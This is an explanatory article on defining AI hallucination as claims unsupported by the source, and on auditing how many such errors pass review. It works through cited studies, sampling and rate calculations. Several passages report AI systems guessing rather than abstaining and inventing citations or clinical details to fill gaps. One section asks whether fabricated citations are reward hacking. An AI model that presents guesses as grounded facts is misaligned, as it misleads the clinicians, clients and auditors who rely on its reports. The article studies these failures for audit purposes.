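# Defining AI hallucination as unsupported output and measuring how much of it goes undetected

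## What an unsupported output is and why undetected errors are counted separately

A hallucination is a statement that an AI system produces without support in its source material. Researchers have proposed other definitions, many of which depend on whether the statement is false, but someone auditing a deployed system usually has the source material and can check the statement against it. Auditors want to know how often the system produces unsupported statements, and how often one passes every check and reaches a person who relies on it. Undetected errors are harder to count because people don't record errors they haven't noticed.

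In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's annual report. The report gives revenue of $40 million for 2024 and $46 million for 2025, and contains no forecast. The summary gives both figures correctly but adds that the supplier expects growth of 12% in 2026. A manager reads the summary, finds 12% reasonable for a company that has just grown by 15%, and approves it. The forecast then goes into a memo to a client.

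In a similar case, EY Canada, part of the accounting and consulting firm EY, withdrew a report in May 2026. National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* says the report used an estimate of $200 billion for both the global market in loyalty points and the value of unredeemed points. It credited one figure to a McKinsey report that did not exist, and the number appeared to come from a little-known fintech blog. EY said it was examining how the report had been approved. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, notes that simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem, because the executive summary put only 30% to 50% of a $200 billion market in unredeemed points, while later pages put unredeemed points alone above $200 billion. Ghani thinks it almost impossible that nobody reviewed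 the text before publication, which is a fair inference.

### Models, sources, claims and traces

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or piece of a word, given the words so far. Its developers first train it on a huge body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). On its own, the model can draw only on the prompt and the patterns it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step that fetches documents and places them in the prompt so that the model can answer from them. An agent is an AI system that completes a task in several steps, using tools such as a database query or a calculator.

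An output's source is the material that should support it. For the analyst's summary, the source is the supplier's report. For a clinical note drafted by AI scribe software, it is the recording or transcript of the medical consultation. For an agent's output, it includes the results its tools returned.

A claim is the smallest statement that somebody can check by itself. "Revenue rose to $46 million in 2025 and should grow by 12% in 2026" contains two claims, and the supplier's report supports only the one about 2025. A claim is grounded if the source supports it, even if the source is wrong. An ungrounded claim can happen to be true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be accurate, but an auditor who checks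 against the reference text counts it as a hallucination because the text does not contain it.

To check an agent's output, the auditor also needs the trace, which records what the agent retrieved, calculated and did before it answered. If an agent writes that a supplier has 14 unpaid invoices, the trace shows whether a database query returned 14, returned nothing, or never ran. The auditor can't tell which of these happened from the agent's sentence alone.

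### Why models produce unsupported statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of how these errors arise, starting with pretraining. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but if a private person's birthday appears once in the training text, or never, nothing else there helps to predict it. A model that closely matches the statistics of its training text will still produce dates where dates usually appear. For an idealised world of random facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect errors on at least a fifth of them, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time,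 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but on this account benchmark scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while an abstention earns zero, so developers who select models by such scores end up selecting for guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on which o4-mini scores higher for accuracy than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. o4-mini answered almost all the questions, 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly.

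*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models from late 2025 would stop guessing if the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that declined every question would have scored.

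These studies don't prove that scoring causes the guessing, because nobody changed the reward during training to measure the effect. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, came closer by testing twelve versions of open models, from before and after post-training, on 900 questions. Post-trained models invented citations far more often overall (56.7% against 4.8%). Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the original base models. However, Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would concentrate where the incentive for it should have been strongest, and it did not. Much of the remaining evidence could be explained by models simply following the instruction "give citations". Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven".

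Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. The two groups seem to disagree mostly about abstention, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as hallucination, which would include declining to answer.

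The argument about rare birthdays applies only partly to a summariser or a RAG system, because the facts are in its prompt. The argument about scoring applies better, since a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Something similar happens in deployed products. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found notes that filled gaps in the source with specific details. In one consultation, the patient's name was inaudible in the recording, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products marked a gap as a gap, so we know this pattern occurs among the failures they found, but not how often the products fill a gap instead of marking it.

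### Four rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose an organisation runs 100 outputs through its usual check. Suppose also that somebody knows the truth about each output, which never happens in practice. An output counts as bad if it contains at least one hallucination.

| | Contains a hallucination | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the check | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Passed by the check | 8 | 74 | 82 |
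| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The flagged rate, the number shown on a dashboard, is 18%. For every 100 outputs, it counts 12 correctly flagged hallucinations and 6 false alarms. The true rate, the share of all outputs that contain a hallucination, is 20%. The undetected rate is 8%, because 8 of every 100 outputs contain a hallucination and pass unflagged. The residual rate divides those 8 outputs by the 82 that passed, which gives just under 10%.

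A hospital can use the undetected rate to estimate how many notes with hallucinations will go undetected. If it produces 10,000 notes a month with this system, it should expect about 800. A doctor reading one approved note needs the residual rate instead, which is the chance that the note contains a hallucination, here about one in ten.

The check in the table flags only 12 of the 20 bad outputs, but its flagged rate (18%) is close to the true rate (20%) because it also flags 6 sound outputs. If a more sensitive setting produced the same 12 catches and 30 false alarms, the flagged rate would rise to 42%, but the same 8 bad outputs would still go undetected. If the check were switched off, the flagged rate would fall to zero and all 20 would go undetected. Interpreting a flagged rate therefore requires knowing the check's sensitivity (the share of bad outputs it flags, here 12 of 20) and its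 specificity (the share of sound outputs it leaves alone, here 74 of 80).

Fox and colleagues measured how much a flagged rate depends on the checker. They had an AI reviewer judge the same 1,295 candidate errors under a strict instruction and then under a lenient one, keeping the notes, model, evidence and settings the same. The reviewer upheld 9.3% of the candidate errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

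Even a more careful count misses some errors. The full census used twelve searches to find candidate errors and a panel of AI models to try to refute them, and it found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes. That figure leaves out any error that all twelve searches missed and any real error that the panel rejected. The true rate in those notes is therefore at least 31.3%, apart from the few findings the panel may have wrongly upheld.

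### What a missed error costs

When someone catches an error, it only has to be corrected. If the manager had compared the summary with the supplier's report, the 12% figure could have been removed in a minute. Checking takes time, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out that it can use up the hours the tool saved. But that lost time stays inside the office and shows up on someone's timesheet.

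An error missed before delivery reaches the client. Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Australian government that credited a law professor with a book that does not exist. An outside reader named Rudge spotted the error because the title lay outside the professor's field and Rudge had never heard of the book (Fortune, 2025). Deloitte later paid a partial refund. The discovery depended on someone who could recognize the error happening to read that page, so such cases cannot show how many similar reports contain errors that no one noticed.

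In medicine the consequences can be worse than a refund. In one chest-pain consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible, and a scribe's note records a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. (No real patient was at risk, since the study used no live clinical traffic.)

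An error in a record can also become a source. If another AI system later summarises that patient's file, its claim of an aspirin allergy will be grounded, because the allergy is in the file. An auditor who compares the new summary with the file will pass it. Anyone checking against the source could have caught the error only in the first note.

The clinician or manager who approves AI output may not reliably catch important errors. The US health research agency AHRQ describes the clinician's new position as "the final filter" for AI output. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. According to epocrates' summary, the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without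 editing them, and 75% of participants considered the drafts safe. This was a small simulation, but a reviewer's feeling that the drafts are fine is weak evidence that they are.

A low rate of corrections is also weak evidence of accuracy. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that residents at the New York hospital system edited a smaller share of discharge summaries when AI had drafted them, but the attending physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones. Anyone who judged quality by how often residents made edits would have wrongly concluded that the AI drafts were better. The errors that survive review are also unlikely to resemble the ones reviewers catch, because reviewers notice absurd figures more readily than plausible ones. An auditor therefore cannot extrapolate from the caught errors to the rest.

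Not every undetected error does damage. Fox and colleagues found 44 cases where a scribe's note turned a phrase like "yesterday" into a specific calendar date. Their panel rated only 2 of them highly important, though 12 were rated critical in a separate clinical grading. The undetected rate measures how many errors reach the people who rely on the output, so the severity of each error has to be graded separately.

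### The order of work in an audit

An auditor who wants the undetected rate has to define, sample, check, estimate and compare, in that order. The definition comes first because a rule written after reading the outputs tends to be fitted to them, and because the choice between a strict and a lenient rule can change the result as much as it did for Fox and colleagues. The sample then has to come from the system's actual outputs and include some that the usual check passed. In the table above, an auditor who looked only at the 18 flagged outputs would learn a good deal about false alarms but would miss the 8 undetected errors.

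The auditor checks each claim in the sample against its source, and for an agent against its trace, more carefully than the routine check does. This check will also miss some errors, so the auditor needs some measure of the checker's sensitivity and specificity to allow for those misses when turning a count into a rate. Only the corrected rate is worth comparing with what the builder (the team or vendor that made or configured the system) believed. It helps to get the builder's estimate in writing before anyone opens the sample, since people who have seen a result tend to remember having expected it.

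## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

The definition must specify whether the auditor checks each claim against the source or against the world. For the claim that the supplier expects to grow by 12%, the auditor could check whether the supplier's annual report contains that forecast or whether the supplier really expects that growth. Researchers call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. The two tests usually give the same result, since most sources are right about most things. Where the results differ, some published studies use the source and others use the world, so two papers can each report a hallucination rate while counting almost none of the same errors.

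### The source or the world

The distinction became established in research on summarisation. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators compared 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, four by models and one by a journalist for each article. They marked any words that the article did not support, true or not, and sorted them into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one article named Sadiq Khan as the likely main rival to Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which the article did not confirm. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article lacks, as when another model gave Goldsmith the first name "Nigel".

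The meaning of these types has since shifted. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the now-standard definitions to a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, in which intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it. The error about Khan would probably change type under these definitions, because the article neither confirms nor denies that he was once mayor.

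*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built largely at Meta, changed the types again and separated hallucination from factual error. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with the model's input (intrinsic) or its training data (extrinsic). Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games have taken place. The answer is wrong, but *HalluLens* doesn't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another of the paper's examples, a document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated because its answer contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

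Bang and colleagues give two reasons for separating hallucination from factuality. Checking factuality requires an outside source of truth, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial. The two problems also have different remedies, since a model that abstains more often will hallucinate less without knowing anything new. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates the two. It follows Augenstein and colleagues in judging a response by whether it matches the evidence the model was supposed to use.

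An auditor can readily use that question but not the training-data category, because hardly anyone outside the developer can search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models had trained on it. An auditor of a deployed system can treat anything that goes beyond the input as unsupported without determining where it came from.

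Other definitions mix the two tests. The US standards agency, NIST, prefers the word "confabulation", which its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) defines as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. That is a factuality test, but NIST also includes output that diverges from the prompt or other input, which is a faithfulness test, and output that contradicts earlier output in the same context. A true fact added to a summary diverges from the input without being false, and it is unclear from NIST's wording whether it counts. It does count under Alansari and Luqman's definition, which covers content that is either factually inaccurate or unsupported.

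### True but unsupported, false but faithful

Crossing the two tests gives four kinds of claim.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded in the source | Revenue of $46 million, copied from a report that gives it correctly | An allergy, copied from a patient file that records it by mistake |
| Not grounded | The year "2016", added to a summary of an article that doesn't date the election | A Conservative MP named "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist |

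Nobody disputes that the revenue figure is fine and that Zac Goldwin is a hallucination. The other two cells are where definitions diverge.

Maynez and colleagues, who supplied both London examples in the bottom row, argue for accepting additions that improve a summary and are factual given the document and associated background knowledge. A good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and a good summary for a particular audience draws on knowledge of that audience. Their results also show that a strict rule can give misleading results. All three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, compared with 73.1% for the best model. The journalists had written these summaries as introductions to their articles, so they were presumably true, but they included things the journalists knew that were not in the text the annotators had. An auditor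 who defines the source too narrowly will get a similarly useless number.

There are still good reasons to count true additions as hallucinations. To exclude them, the auditor would have to check every unsupported claim against outside sources, which takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible. The process that produces true additions also produces false ones. In the same study, over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Today's models are far stronger and their additions are probably right much more often, but that also gives reviewers less reason to check them.

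In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explore hospital patient records through database queries. Some queries capped the number of rows returned, so the medication lists were incomplete, and models added drugs they guessed from the diagnosis and the usual combinations of treatments. A factuality check would pass every correct guess. But a doctor reading such a list can't tell which drugs came from the record, and the next patient may not be on the usual combination.

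The safer rule is to count additions as hallucinations even when they are true, and to widen the source where counting them would be silly. If everyone agrees that a summary may mention the year of an election or the full name of a well-known regulator, the auditor can attach a list of permitted background facts to the source.

A false claim copied faithfully from a bad source does the reader the same harm as one the AI system invented, which is an argument for counting it as a hallucination. But the auditor usually can't detect such an error without a second source. Counting the ones that happen to come to light would also blame the AI system for a fault in the records. If a hospital replaced its summariser in response, the patient's record would still list the wrong allergy.

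A separate tally addresses both concerns. Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, plan something close to this for a study of 200 patients at a hospital in Brescia, Italy. Their system uses the discharge report and a transcript of the discharge interview to write a plain-language supplement to the report. The physician who reviews each supplement records any errors and whether they can be traced to the report or the interview.

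### Published rates that count different errors

Liu, Yu and colleagues count as hallucination only statements that are true but unsupported. In their benchmark, DDR-Bench, an agent receives a database but no question, explores it with queries and Python code, and reports what it finds. They worried that models might recall facts from training instead of finding them in the data, which would spoil the benchmark. So they sampled 1,850 of the agents' findings and looked for correct facts that nobody could have inferred from the agent's inputs, including the query results. In the company accounts, for example, models attributed changes in the figures to real events, such as acquisitions, that the data did not mention.

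Averaged over three databases, the rates ran from 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.69% for Qwen3-Next. (The paper's text puts them below 5%, but two of the ten averages in its table are higher.) If the sample was spread evenly, each model had only about 60 findings per database, so one case would change a model's rate for that database by more than a percentage point. The bigger danger is reading these figures as general hallucination rates, because they would not include an acquisition that never happened.

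By contrast, Liu, Gangal and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to a stated reference. They leave out claims that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts. If the reference is the agent's own data, they would class a correct guess about an acquisition as "unknown". A system could score 5% on DDR-Bench's measure and zero on this one, or the reverse.

The hospital study in Brescia uses yet another classification. Pelizzari and colleagues define hallucinations as content that the source documents don't support, such as an invented diagnosis. They put contradictions and factual errors, such as a dose that differs from the one in the discharge report, in separate categories. They also include recommendations that depart from clinical guidelines, a standard from outside the source. A reader who wants the share of documents with any unsupported claim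 would have to combine several of their categories.

Some definitions of hallucination are broad enough to include quite different kinds of error. In a scheme by Huang and colleagues that Alansari and Luqman summarise, a model that writes a paragraph when the user asked for one sentence has produced a faithfulness hallucination. An auditor would class this as a failure to follow instructions, and every claim in the paragraph may be grounded.

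### Testing a single definition on hard cases

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* is the most explicit recent attempt to bring these definitions together. It requires the evaluator to specify a reference world model, a view and a conflict policy. The reference world model is whatever fixes the truth for the task, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page. The view is the part of that model the AI system can see. The conflict policy determines which source to follow when two disagree. *C(y)* is the set of claims in the output *y*, and a truth function *T(x, c)* labels each claim *c* true, false or unknown, given the input *x*. The output counts as a hallucination if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one claim in *C(y)*.

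An auditor can use much of this immediately. For example, the conflict policy exposes a gap in the Brescia protocol, which lists therapies "not discussed during the discharge encounter or absent from" the discharge report as examples of hallucination. Taken literally, this wording makes a drug in the report a hallucination if nobody mentioned it aloud. It was probably meant to cover only drugs that appear in neither source, but two physicians could read the form differently and produce different counts.

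The view matters most for agents. With the incomplete medication lists, the database held the full list, but the agent received only part of it. A drug the agent guessed correctly is grounded if the auditor takes the whole database as the source, but a hallucination if the source is only what the query returned. The second choice, which Liu, Yu and colleagues also made, is better because it tests whether the agent had grounds for what it wrote.

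The definition makes some agent errors easy to classify. In one example, a user tells an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that tries to click a Submit button has hallucinated the button. If it describes the page correctly and then presses Cancel, it has made a planning error, which the auditor should record separately.

It handles additions poorly. The supplier's report neither states nor denies that revenue will grow by 12%, so the forecast is labelled unknown and not counted. Liu, Gangal and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model answering a question about Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, adds that the country has two million inhabitants. They label the claim unknown, though most auditors would want to count an invented population figure as a hallucination.

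The auditor can fix this in two ways. One is to declare the source complete, so that anything absent from it is false, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues do for a news article in their summarisation example. The other is to read each sentence of a summary as if it began "the report says that...", which makes the forecast false because it isn't in the report. Either fix works, but the written definition has to include the one chosen. Otherwise, two teams that both cite *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* could report very different rates.

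#### Paraphrase, inference and interpretation

The supplier's report does not contain the sentence "revenue rose by 15%", but the increase can be calculated from its figures of 40 and 46, so no sensible definition would count the sentence as a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues exempt paraphrases and anything that a reader can infer from the document. It is harder to decide how far inference may go. They treat "President Obama" as an intrinsic hallucination in the summary of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting the two. Many auditors would accept the phrase as background knowledge. A workable rule is to allow whatever follows from the source by arithmetic and the ordinary meaning of words, plus the agreed list of background facts. This rule allows the 15% claim but not "revenue rose because of strong demand".

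This limit applies most often to interpretation. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the US and asked questions a reporter might ask. Of 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. Few involved invented names or numbers. Typically, the tools added descriptions that the documents didn't support, such as that an article was "written for a general audience", or dropped the attribution from an opinion, such as by presenting a senator's view of TikTok's dangers as fact. More seriously, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document did not mention.

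One person did all the labelling, and the paper's methods and results sections give different counts of ChatGPT and Gemini responses, so the rates for individual tools are unreliable. The kinds of error are still informative. Many of them would not count as hallucinations under a rule that counts only refuted claims, since no document contradicts the claim that an article was meant for a general audience. To catch them, an auditor needs a written rule that an opinion reported in the source supports a claim only if the claim attributes the opinion to whoever holds it.

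Hedged claims need a similar rule. Liu, Gangal and colleagues rightly warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. But their definition excludes vague hedges, so a model's unsupported claims could go uncounted if it added "probably" to all of them. "The supplier will probably grow by 12%" should still count as a hallucination, because nothing in the report supports it.

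#### Old versions and missing answers

Suppose a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 on a Tuesday, and on Wednesday its assistant tells a customer 30 days. If the search step fetched the old policy, the claim is grounded in what the model received, and the fault lies in the search index. The claim is a hallucination if the search step fetched the new policy. The auditor can tell these cases apart only if the trace records which version the system retrieved. Liu, Gangal and colleagues likewise recommend using a fixed version of the reference, such as a dated snapshot of Wikipedia. Answers based on outdated documents belong in the separate tally of source errors.

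When the source holds no answer, any specific answer is unsupported. Bang and colleagues test this by asking about things that don't exist, including an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" and a Hong Kong bookshop called "Storyhouse", and they count any information about them as hallucination. In a deployed system, the thing usually exists but the retrieved documents don't cover it, so a refuted-only rule would again label the answer unknown. Missing this case matters because the user has asked a question and is likely to act on the reply.

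#### Refusals and omissions

The opposite mistake is to refuse when the answer is available. "I can't answer that" contains no claim about the source, so it isn't a hallucination, but a system that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and be useless. Bang and colleagues therefore report false refusals separately. Their results, for models from 2024, also show that the hallucination rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated per answer given or per question asked. On short questions that Wikipedia could answer, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the time and got 48% of its answers wrong, while GPT-4o refused 4% of the time and got 45% wrong. Their rates per answer are similar, but as a share of all questions asked, Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on about 8% and GPT-4o on about 43%.

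Some refusals contain a claim, and that claim can be a hallucination. "The report gives no revenue figure for 2024" counts as one if the report does give that figure. "The file records no allergies" counts if the agent retrieved only two pages of the file, because it had no support for a claim about the whole file, even if the claim turns out to be right.

An omission is not a claim either, so a summary of the annual report may leave out a major lawsuit and still have every sentence grounded. Pelizzari and colleagues list omissions separately. Their examples include missing follow-up appointments and missing warnings about side effects, which can hurt a patient as much as an invented drug. But leaving out a few words can make a claim unsupported. If a contract offers a 5% rebate on orders above $10,000 and the summary says the supplier offers a 5% rebate, the auditor should count the sentence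 as a hallucination, because the contract doesn't support it as written.

### One answer, three rates

Suppose the supplier's annual report also gives a headcount of 310, a misprint for 130, and shows that profit rose. An assistant gives an answer with five claims about the supplier, and three auditors score it. The first follows Maynez and colleagues and counts claims that the report doesn't support. The second follows Liu, Gangal and colleagues, without declaring the report complete, and counts only claims that the report refutes. The third follows Alansari and Luqman and counts any claim that is unsupported or false.

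| Claim in the answer | In the annual report | In the world | Unsupported | Refuted by the report | Unsupported or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose by 15% in 2025 | $40 million, then $46 million | True | No | No | No |
| The supplier has 310 employees | 310 | False | No | No | Yes |
| Its head office is in Leeds | Nothing | True | Yes | No | Yes |
| It expects growth of 12% in 2026 | Nothing | False | Yes | No | Yes |
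| Its profit fell in 2025 | Profit rose | False | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of claims counted | | | 60% | 20% | 80% |

The auditors could all be careful and still report 20%, 60% and 80% for the same answer. Auditors could also report the same rate while counting different claims. A fourth auditor who ignored the report and counted every false claim would also get 60%, but would count the headcount claim instead of the head office claim. An auditor using DDR-Bench's rule would get 20%, the same as under the refuted-only rule, but would count the head office claim instead of the profit claim.

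The rules agree about this answer as a whole, because it contains at least one hallucination under every rule. They would disagree about an answer whose only flaw was the sentence about Leeds.

### A definition to write down

The auditor of the analyst's assistant could write the following before opening the sample. The last clause adds little work and lets a reader recompute the rate under most of the other definitions.

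A hallucination is a claim in the output that the source does not support, whether or not the claim is true. The source is everything the system received for this output (the prompt, the documents in the version it retrieved, and the results its tools returned), plus the attached list of background facts. It excludes anything else the model may have learned in training. The source supports a claim if it states the claim, or if the claim follows from it by arithmetic and the ordinary meaning of words. A reported opinion supports only a claim that identifies whose opinion it is, and a hedge such as "probably" does not replace support. If two documents conflict, the audited accounts override every other document, but a claim that correctly reports the conflict is supported. If the source does not answer the question, any specific answer is a hallucination, as is any unsupported statement about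 what the source contains or lacks, but a plain refusal is not. The auditor separately counts claims copied correctly from a wrong or outdated source, refusals when the source held the answer, omissions, and failures to follow instructions. If an omission leaves behind a claim that the source does not support, that claim is also a hallucination. For each hallucination, the auditor records whether the source contradicts the claim or does not address it, and whether the claim is true, false or not known to be either.

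## Drawing the sample and splitting answers into claims

The written definition ties each claim to what the system received, so the audit depends on a record made when the system answered. For each output, the log needs to include the prompt, the full text of every retrieved passage (not just a link, because the linked page can change), the version of each document and the version of the model. For an agent, it also needs to include the full trace, including errors and empty results. Nobody can reliably reconstruct this record later, so logging has to start before the period the audit covers.

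*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of answers about European cardiology guidelines in which only 284 of 606 flagged items were true hallucinations. Another 235 were the verifier's mistakes, 50 were deviations between sources, and 37 were mismatches between versions. For the last two groups, about one flag in seven, the verdict depended on the choice of document or edition. Without that information in the log, an auditor could easily have counted those 87 items as hallucinations.

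### Choosing which outputs the rate describes

Next, the auditor writes down the population, meaning the outputs that the final rate will describe. "Client memos that the assistant drafted for the London office from September to November" is a usable population because it specifies the users, the task and the dates. If the builder changed the model in October, the auditor should treat the periods before and after the change separately.

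The measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on whose questions are sampled. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems on the kinds of questions that legal experts, civil officers and ordinary citizens ask. One system combined keyword search with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On questions about a national civil code, it hallucinated in 26% of its answers to experts' questions and 80% of its answers to citizens' questions. A firm that tested this system only on its own lawyers' questions would greatly underestimate how often it hallucinates for the public.

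The auditor sorts the population of outputs into groups (strata) and draws at random from each, so the sample can include more high-stakes outputs than a plain random sample would. Suppose the analyst's assistant produces 10,000 outputs a month, and the auditor draws 200 from each of two strata.

| | Outputs in the month | Sampled | Containing a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summaries | 9,000 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
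| Client memos | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% |

A plain random sample of 400 would have contained only about 40 client memos. Because client memos make up half of this sample but only a tenth of the month's work, the auditor has to weight each stratum's rate by its share of the month's work: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Dividing the 50 bad outputs by 400 would give 12.5%, which overstates the overall rate. In general, the overall rate is the sum of *W* × *p* over the strata, where *W* is a stratum's share of the population and *p* is its rate in the sample.

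Outputs that the usual check flagged and outputs that it passed should go in separate strata. Within each stratum, a random-number generator should pick the outputs. If the log for one of them is missing, the auditor should report the gap instead of substituting a more convenient output. (The number to draw depends on how narrow a confidence interval the organisation needs.)

Reweighting can't represent outputs that had no chance of selection. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built the AuthenHallu benchmark from real conversations between people and language models, held between April and August 2023. They started with a million conversations, kept English ones with exactly two exchanges, dropped requests for stories and code, and grouped the remaining 25,600 or so by topic. They then chose 400, in proportion to the size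 of each group, taking those closest to the group's centre instead of drawing at random. The sample covers typical questions well, but unusual questions far from a group's centre had no chance of selection, and models may well do worst on those.

### Complaints, ratings and test sets

Complaints and thumbs-down ratings are easier to collect than a random sample, but they miss errors that users don't notice, such as the 12% growth forecast. Users also complain about slow answers, refusals and tone, so a rise in complaints may have nothing to do with hallucination.

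Most users don't comment on whether an answer was good or bad. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, recruited 146 people to plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with AI assistants. The participants gave no feedback on the assistant's answers in 72% of the 2,124 conversations, and said something negative in only about 3%. This feedback came from remarks in the chat rather than button presses, and recruits may behave differently from customers, but silence is still a poor sign that an answer was right. Complaints remain useful because they show the auditor kinds of error to look for.

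Simulated users are no substitute. Wang and colleagues also had language models play the user in 1,856 conversations, and these gave positive feedback more than 99% of the time. The human participants asked more specific questions in most scenarios, and they reported more hallucinations. Wang and colleagues suggest that requests for details such as a weather forecast or a web address pushed the assistants beyond what they knew. (The participants judged their own conversations while outside annotators judged the simulated ones, so the comparison is loose.)

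Hand-picked test sets have a different bias, since whoever builds one decides how hard it is. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports results on difficult conversations based on production data and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. That test concerned disallowed content, but the same warning applies to hallucination rates measured on hand-picked sets.

A test set can even rank systems in the wrong order. On benchmark questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Das and colleagues found hallucinations in 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with keyword search and 48% with search by meaning. On 71 questions that a legal expert wrote separately, the rates were 42% with keyword search and 25% with search by meaning. The expert's set contained many more questions with false premises, but the order also reversed among general research questions, so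 reweighting by question type would not have corrected the ranking. With only 71 questions, chance may explain part of the reversal. A buyer choosing between the two systems would still do better to sample its own users' questions.

### Splitting an answer into claims

After drawing a sample, the auditor must split each answer into claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the usual method in *FActScore*. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and found that a sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average. In 40% of sentences, some pieces were supported and others weren't, so a verdict on the whole sentence would have hidden which ones were unsupported.

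Their unit, the atomic fact, is essentially a claim in the sense used above. A language model first split each biography into facts, human annotators corrected the split, and a second group checked each fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%.

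This score rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly satisfy these assumptions, but claims checked against a patient file don't satisfy any of them very well.

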